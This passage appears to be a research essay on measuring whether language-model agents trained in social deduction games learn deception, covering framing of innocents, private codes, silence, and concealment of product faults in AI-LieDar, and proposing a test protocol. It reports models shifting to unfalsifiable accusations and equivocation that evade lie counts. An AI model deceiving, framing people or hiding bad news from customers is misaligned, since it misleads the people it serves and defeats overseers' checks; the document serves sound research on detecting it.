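The higher share doesn't prove that the agent has become more inclined to lie, either. Its true claims fell from 30 to 5 and its lies from 30 to 10. The reward may have strengthened lying relative to telling the truth, or the agent may have stopped talking wherever talk had no effect, and the claims that still mattered to a Werewolf happened to be mostly false. Silence also leaves only 15 claims to measure, so the 67% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and 100 messages are too few to distinguish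 it from 50%.

Counting lies misses deception that involves no false statements. If an impostor had copied the Among Us crewmates who learned to send only a newline, everyone would have falsely believed it was a crewmate on every turn, but the count would have been zero. Private codes raise a similar problem. Two Werewolves that trained together might use the word "honestly" to tell each other which innocent player to vote against, and a count of lies could miss this because every sentence containing the word could be true.

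Language drift can also make an honest speaker look deceptive. In the signalling game with two buttons, if the speaker and listener have swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue", the speaker says "push red" whenever blue is correct. Every message is false in ordinary English, but the listener understands it correctly. To judge whether a message misleads, a researcher has to know how the listener interprets it.

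He and colleagues measured a real shift of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches of their Qwen3-4B model in six social deduction games. It could see every player's role and private information, but not which version of the model was speaking. An accusation counted as framing only if the speaker knew that the accused was innocent, so an honest player's wrong guess did not count. The labels for hidden players changed as follows:

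| Share of hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Frames a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |

(The figures for known falsehoods leave out one game, Undercover, where hidden players often describe the other side's secret word as if it were their own.)

He and colleagues conclude that training changed how the model deceives rather than how much. The model moved from claims that the game's record could refute to accusations that it couldn't, such as a hidden player calling an innocent player's behaviour "very suspicious". Counting only known falsehoods would therefore make the model look more honest after training. The labels seem fairly reliable, since the researchers agreed with all 16 cases of framing or white lies in a random sample they read. The comparison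 with the imitation stage also matters, because nearly a quarter of the total rise in framing came before reinforcement learning began.

The model went through a phase of copying other players' speeches, and this degenerate habit may explain part of the rise. In one game of Chameleon, where four players know a secret word and a fifth has to hide that they don't, the hidden player repeated an honest player's mistaken accusation nearly word for word. All five players then voted against an innocent player. Under the labelling rule, the repeated accusation counts as framing, but the model also copied speeches when it played honest roles. In Werewolf, for example, a villager named Shirley repeated a speech that referred to Shirley in the third person.

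However, copying can't explain the final figure for framing. The share of hidden players' speeches that nearly copied an opponent's rose from 2% to 45% after 120 updates, then fell to 3% after 240, when framing was at its highest. By then the model was writing its own accusations, though often from templates.

Between updates 180 and 240, framing rose from 34% to 40%, while the hidden side's win rate against Gemma, the training opponent, fell from 74.4% to 63.9%. Much of that fall came from other errors, such as spies who stopped sabotaging missions in Resistance, so it doesn't show that framing was useless. But it is unclear how much framing contributed to winning at any stage.

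### Fooling one model and fooling people

A model trained to mislead a fixed opponent may learn only what that opponent fails to check. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this happened to the hidden side, since reinforcement learning improved its results against Gemma but not against the unfamiliar Qwen3.8-27B. Imitation, by contrast, had raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B from 26.7% to 37.5%. The majority side's gains from reinforcement learning also carried over, probably because votes and contradictions are evidence regardless of who is playing, while the success of a misleading message depends on the weaknesses of its audience.

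Fooling some listeners takes little skill. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, naming a player made the others more likely to vote against that player. An impostor could exploit this without telling a believable story or modeling what the crewmates thought. People can ask for details, notice that the supposed victim is still talking, and remember the trick in the next game. Zhang and colleagues also warn that results against other language models don't show what will happen with people, who may interpret confidence and deception differently.

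A model's tendency to mislead can carry over to new settings even if its skill at misleading doesn't. He and colleagues tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. Outright falsehoods fell from 46.6% of conversations after imitation to 30.8% after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. Partial lies, in which the assistant conceals or equivocates, rose from 27.2% to 45.3%. Truthful answers did not change significantly. The model had never trained on these conversations, but it again moved away from statements that somebody could refute. GPT-6-Luna played the customer and judged the answers, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have been fooled.

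Training without human partners can produce bluffs that work on people. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Solly, an agent that reached the level of elite human players in a reduced form of Liar's Poker through self-play. A bid in that game is a claim about hidden information, and Solly's bids deceived strong opponents effectively. But players can only bid, challenge or rebid, and the paper rates the result's relevance outside the game as negligible. Solly also trained against opponents that improved along with it, rather than one weak, unchanging listener. The result is evidence that game training can teach a model to fool people, but it provides little evidence about open conversation or about training against a single model such as Gemma.

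For conversation, the most direct evidence against the doubt would come from having people play with the untrained and trained versions of the model without knowing which is which. If they formed more false beliefs with the trained version, and still did so after several games and a warning about its methods, then a skill learned on one model would have carried over to people. A large gain against strong models from other families would be weaker evidence, since those models may share blind spots with the one used in training.

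## Experiments that tell deception from degenerate play

Games with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to rule out simpler explanations first. The simplest is that no player acts on the messages.

### Signals without listeners

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that researchers often conflate. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages correlate with what it sees or does. *Positive listening* means that the messages change what another agent does. In the paper's experiment, signalling arose by accident, even though no agent was listening.

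Two small neural networks played a game in which each chose a move and received a reward that depended on both moves. Each network had its own payoff table. Both networks saw both tables, which changed at random every round. Before moving, each sent the other a single symbol. The researchers measured the mutual information between a network's symbol and its own next move. With two possible moves, this ranges from 0 (no link) to 0.69 (the symbol fully predicts the move). They then trained new networks under altered conditions, including one in which the listener always read a random symbol instead of the one sent.

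| Training | Link between symbol and move |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Listener reads random symbols | 0.198 |
| No training for the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for moves and messages | 0.028 |

An agent's symbols predicted its own moves just as well when no other agent could read them. To choose a move, a network needs internal features that distinguish situations calling for different moves. The message output uses the same features, so even with random weights it tends to send different symbols before different moves. The link between symbols and moves almost vanished when a separate network produced the messages.

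In the normal set-up, changing the speaker's symbol had almost no effect on the listener's move in 89% of games with two moves and 99.9% of games with eight. The listeners had little to gain from using the symbols, because the payoff tables already predicted the speaker's move about as well.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same accident can happen wherever one network produces both speech and actions, as a language model does in Werewolf. If Fay's speeches vary with whom she is about to vote against, a researcher could wrongly infer that she is steering the village, when the speeches and votes may be related only because the same network produced both.

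### Replaying a game with a different message

To find out whether a message matters, a researcher can save the game just before it, change the message, and let the other players continue. Take some invented figures. Fay, a Werewolf, accuses Ana in 100 games and makes a bland remark in another 100. Ana gets 60% of the other villagers' votes in the first group and 30% in the second, so the accusation seems to add 30 points. But Fay may accuse Ana mainly when the others already doubt her. The researcher therefore returns to the 100 games with an accusation and has the villagers vote again after reading something else:

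| What the villagers read from Fay | Votes for Ana |
|---|---|
| The original accusation | 60% |
| A bland remark taken from another game | 52% |
| Nothing | 41% |

Replacing the accusation with a bland remark lowers Fay's result by only 8 points. The other 22 points of the apparent effect existed before she spoke.

Deleting the speech gives a larger figure, 19 points, but this is misleading because the villagers may find Fay's silence suspicious and vote for her instead. Lowe and colleagues also caution that neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. A blank message may therefore disrupt a listener's behavior even if the original contained no useful information. Training a second set of agents with no channel doesn't isolate the effect of communication either. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that a channel adds capacity to the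 network, which can help the agents learn even if they never communicate through it.

Shuffling avoids the blank input. The researcher gives each game a speech that the same model made at the same stage of another game, with the names adjusted, so the villagers still read ordinary speeches but the link to the current game is gone. Lowe and colleagues' own measure, the *causal influence of communication*, compares all the messages a speaker might send in one situation:

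C = Σ p(m) Σ π(a | s, m) · log₂ [ π(a | s, m) / π(a | s) ]

Here, s is the situation, p(m) is the probability that the speaker sends message m, π(a | s, m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after message m, and π(a | s) is the average of that probability over the messages. If two messages are equally likely and a villager votes for Ana with probability 0.60 after one and 0.52 after the other, C is about 0.005 bits. It would be 1 bit if the message decided the vote, and 0 if it made no difference. For long messages, Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages from the speaker's policy.

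The calculation has to hold the situation fixed. Villagers might vote against anyone a trusted player accuses, but against the accuser if they distrust him. Accusations affect their votes in both cases, but an average over all games could show no link between accusations and votes.

Paraphrasing a message can test for a private convention. In the Among Us team whose convention was to stay silent, replacing a crewmate's silence (a newline) with "I saw nothing" would hardly change the meaning in English, but the whole team would vote that crewmate out. If a rewording that barely changes the meaning changes the outcome this much, the players are responding to something other than what the words mean.

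Replays still can't distinguish deception from honest persuasion, because a true accusation also moves votes. But they would add a good deal to the vote-steering experiment of Zhang and colleagues, who call for such interventions. Replacing messages also misses deception by action, as when an impostor misleads a witness by pretending to work on a task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies agents in a visual version of Among Us and illustrates five kinds of non-verbal deception, all of which happen outside meetings.

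### What the listeners believe

Players can change their votes without changing their beliefs, so a claim of deception also needs evidence about beliefs. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark that collects this evidence. It covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games of Among Us, none of which involved training. In 1,920 games, a model played against copies of itself, and in the rest, one model played the crewmates and another the impostors.

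Every living player states its beliefs twice per meeting, once before anyone speaks and once after the discussion but before the vote. It gives each other player a probability of being an impostor. Mirakhor's main measure of deception is the fall in suspicion:

ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

An impostor who lowers the crewmates' suspicion from 0.5 to 0.3 during the discussion scores +0.2. All 21 models had negative average scores against copies of themselves, from −0.005 to −0.167, so the crewmates suspected the impostors more after the discussion than before it. The impostors still won about a quarter of these games. The rules strongly affected the win rate, since four crewmates won 94% of their games against one impostor and 46% against two.

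In games between different models, Mirakhor rated each model from its win rate in each role. The crewmate rating rose with the accuracy of the model's beliefs about who the impostors were (a correlation of +0.81). The impostor rating correlated only +0.22 with ΔS, and +0.47 with a score that combined kills and survival. Two other standard ways of turning wins into ratings were no better at identifying deception. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, without deceiving anybody.

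The first half of that conclusion is plausible, and it is a good reason not to infer deceptive skill from wins. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made such an inference in *Among Us*, using an Elo-style rating to suggest that leading models win more because they deceive better. But the correlations are less certain than they look. Mirakhor's 95% interval for the +0.22 runs from −0.10 to +0.42, and it accounts only for chance in which games and meetings were sampled. Treating the 20 models as the sample widens it to roughly −0.25 to +0.60, so a substantial link is still possible. The same correlation was +0.65 among models playing themselves, but weak crewmates could explain that, because a model that plays crewmate badly will suspect its own impostors less and lose to them more often.

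The second half, that nobody deceived anyone, doesn't follow, because ΔS measures the effect of the whole meeting, including what the witnesses report. Suppose the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor starts at 0.30, and a witness's account would raise it to 0.60 if the impostor kept quiet. The impostor's false alibi holds it to 0.45. ΔS is −0.15, even though the alibi left suspicion 0.15 lower than silence would have. Replaying the meeting with a neutral speech in place of the alibi would reveal the alibi's effect.

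AmongUs-X also helped both the liars and their listeners. After a kill, the program picks an alibi for the impostor and offers a menu of three cover stories, and a filter rejects speeches that give the impostor away. With the filter on, 54.6% of the impostors' speeches contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The program also checks claims about location against its records and marks some of them as lies in the listeners' prompts, which may be one reason why talking helped the impostors so little. Without these aids, the models confessed to murders and copied each other's accusations. The filter cut such copying by crewmates from 24.9% to 8.4% of their speeches. Because the program prepares the lies, AmongUs-X mostly measures how well a model delivers them, and provides little evidence of whether the model would invent one.

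Another check is whether stated beliefs match outcomes. Mirakhor reports that in games between different models they were well calibrated, meaning that a stated 30% came true about 30% of the time. However, impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players judged in this calculation, depending on the model, whereas under the rules they make up 20% to 40% of a crewmate's companions when a game starts. The data used in the calculation must therefore differ from the set-up described. In self-play, where impostors made up a plausible 29% of the players judged, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average.

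### Nine unfamiliar opponents

Zhang and colleagues' full-game training is the most thorough test so far of whether a strategy survives new players. The policy that played the entire village earned nothing directly for winning. Its reward for a game was

R = λ₁ · reading + λ₂ · influence + λ₃ · events − λ₄ · format errors − λ₅ · leaks

*Reading* scores the roles named in the villagers' private notes, and *influence* scores how well the villagers steer votes. *Events* covers useful steps such as removing a Werewolf, and *leaks* are illegal disclosures of hidden information. Each λ is a weight. The win rate is not one of these terms, so it could serve as a separate check. During training, it rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

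The researchers then put nine models in the Werewolves' seats and played 100 nine-player games against each:

| Model playing the Werewolves | Village wins | Role identification (F1) | Werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.638 | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.643 | 84.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 0.572 | 78.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 0.599 | 80.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 0.606 | 85.0% |
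| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.577 | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 0.596 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.554 | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 0.523 | 62.1% |

(F1 is 1 if the villagers name exactly the right players, and falls if they miss Werewolves or accuse innocents.)

With 100 games, the standard error is about 2 points for the top result and 4.5 for the bottom one. Kimi-K2.5 was clearly a harder opponent than Qwen3-4B, but the order of the opponents in the middle is unreliable. The villagers also identified roles less accurately in the games they found harder, which suggests that their wins depended partly on working out who the other players were. Seven of the nine opponents come from the Qwen family, so the test is less varied than the number of opponents suggests.

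None of the nine models had trained to beat these villagers, so the table doesn't show how exploitable the villagers are. The silent Among Us crewmates would probably have beaten nine unfamiliar impostors too, as long as none of the impostors had learned to keep quiet. To look for such a weakness, a researcher could freeze the villagers and train the Werewolves' model against them for as many updates as the villagers had. If the village still won 80% of its games, its strategy would be fairly sound, but a 20% win rate would mean that the results in the table were mostly due to the Werewolves' inexperience against these villagers.

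The table has no row for untrained villagers either, so it can't show how much of each win rate came from training. Prompts alone can also change the win rate. In a separate test on Werewolf without any training, Zhang and colleagues had models write down who they thought the Werewolves were and whom they wanted to influence. This raised the village's win rate with Qwen2.5-7B from 24% to 37%. With Qwen3-4B, planning influence without stating beliefs lowered it from 21% to 12%, while doing both raised it to 34%. An untrained baseline therefore has to use the same prompts as the trained model, or the effect of the prompts will be mistaken for an effect of training.

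### Ratings of complete games

A strategy can beat unfamiliar models and still look absurd to a person. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected blinded ratings of nine-player games, half with trained villagers and half with untrained ones. Each group received 89 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the raters judged | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
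| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The trained villagers scored higher on strategic correctness in 42 of 74 matched pairs of games, the same in 30 and lower in 2. Their gain in human-like play was smaller and not statistically significant (P = 0.067), and even the trained villagers scored below the midpoint of the scale on every measure.

Ratings like these can expose a stock phrase that wins games, because a reader notices when an argument has no evidence behind it. The raters were told not to reward a side just for winning. But they saw every player's role and the villagers' private notes, which is more than any player sees, so they could judge whether a speech matched the speaker's reasoning but not whether it would have fooled them as players. The researchers also excluded games with broken output or automatic replacement speeches, so the ratings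 provide little evidence of how often play degenerated completely.

It is also unclear how many of the ratings came from people. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited human participants. But they repeated the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the Werewolves, because that model overlapped with what they call the scalable evaluator. This suggests that a language model did some of the rating, possibly for the matched pairs used in the significance tests. The gains remained when those games were excluded. But if a model supplied many of the ratings, the ratings are weaker evidence that the play looks sound to people.

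### Rules that leave fewer loopholes

Another approach is to design the game so that degenerate play gives no advantage. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new hidden-role game partly for this reason and partly because models' training data includes so many strategy guides for familiar games.

Five players go on three missions. At the start of each, every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who helps the mission, or a Defector, who sabotages it. A mission has up to five rounds. In each round, the players pass around a shared hand of cards and secretly play one each. The group then sees the five shuffled cards, talks, and votes on whether to continue or retreat. At the end, the Cooperators can accuse somebody of being a Defector.

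An early version had an easy solution: always cooperate, retreat after the first round and accuse nobody. Cooperators earned too much just for playing helpful cards and for making no accusation. A model that had learned this strategy would never lie, and a researcher could take it for an honest one. The designers therefore required the rewards to meet three conditions:

- Catching a Defector pays more than accusing nobody, which pays more than accusing a Cooperator.
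- Choosing to defect earns points in itself.
- If the group retreats without catching a Defector, the Defectors outscore the Cooperators.

The third condition removes the easy solution, because retreating and accusing nobody now lets any Defector present win the mission. Lying must also have some chance of success, so the cards are designed to let a Defector plausibly blame harmful cards on bad luck. Even five Cooperators playing as well as possible play three harmful cards about 9% of the time. The designers then searched all whole-number rewards from −20 to 20 and kept those that gave a Defector an expected advantage of 3 to 10 points, to compensate for the risk.

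(The description of the experiments sets the rewards for accusing a Defector and a Cooperator equal, which would break the first condition. The example in the paper uses +5 and −5, so a missing minus sign is the likely reason.)

The study covered more than 1,000 games with 12 models, the newest from 2025, in ten settings that shared the same rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. Some models behaved very differently across settings. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in a fantasy quest and 95% in an insurance company, so a single figure for a model's willingness to deceive would be misleading. Models that were better at spotting Defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. When Defectors misled the others, they mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame. Falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptions.

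The balance may not hold as well in practice as in theory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which cooperated 95% and 88% of the time, had the two highest skill ratings, and the two models that cooperated least had the lowest. The low-rated models may just have played worse, but the same pattern would appear if cooperating were still the easier way to score.

Nobody has tested the rules against a model trained by reinforcement learning, either. Olson and colleagues built no training framework because they did not want to help produce better deceivers. They assumed in their calculation that Cooperators play sensibly and that the possible accusations are equally likely. Reinforcement learning would search far more strategies than the designers considered, and they had already overlooked one, early retreat. It could also exploit patterns in the play of whichever models filled the other four seats.

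### A minimal protocol

Each of these tests has a gap that another can fill. A small team could combine them in five steps:

1. *Keep the untrained model.* Run it in the same roles, deals and prompts as the trained one. If imitation came before reinforcement learning, keep that version too.
2. *Test several checkpoints.* The model of He and colleagues went through a phase of copying other players' speeches, which a test of the final version alone would have missed.
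3. *Change the other players.* Use models from other families, and teammates from a separate training run. Then freeze the trained model and train new opponents against it.
4. *Replace messages and ask about beliefs.* Save the game before a suspicious message, try a neutral speech and a plain paraphrase, and ask the listeners each time who they think is lying.
5. *Count lies per checkable claim.* Report this next to the number of claims per message, so that a model that has merely gone quiet doesn't look reformed.

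The last step needs a separate count of evasive and misleading remarks. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly equivocated rather than lied outright, and that deception rarely improved their win rate. Rates per message can be hard to interpret. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, found deception in 28.65% of messages between GPT-5.4 agents whose goals were fully aligned, but in only 21.65% between competing agents, who had more reason to deceive. A rate per message also leaves out the times an agent could have misled someone by speaking but stayed silent.

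Together, the results of the five steps point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False claims are common, but replacing them leaves beliefs unchanged | Errors or a stock phrase |
| Messages work on old teammates, but not on strangers or after a paraphrase | A private convention |
| Messages mislead the training opponent and nobody else | A quirk of that opponent |
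| The untrained model misleads others just as often | A tendency that predates the game |
| Messages mislead new listeners, help the speaker, and are more frequent than before training | Learned deception |

If new opponents learn not to be misled by the messages after some training, the last explanation can still be right. The model would have learned a form of deception that works only on inexperienced listeners.

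The number of games needed depends on how often the model makes checkable claims. Suppose the share of those claims that are lies rises from 50% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 130 checkable claims from each version of the model. A model that makes 15 such claims in every 100 messages has to send nearly 900 messages to make that many. It will need more if it repeats the same lie throughout a game, because repeated claims are not independent evidence.
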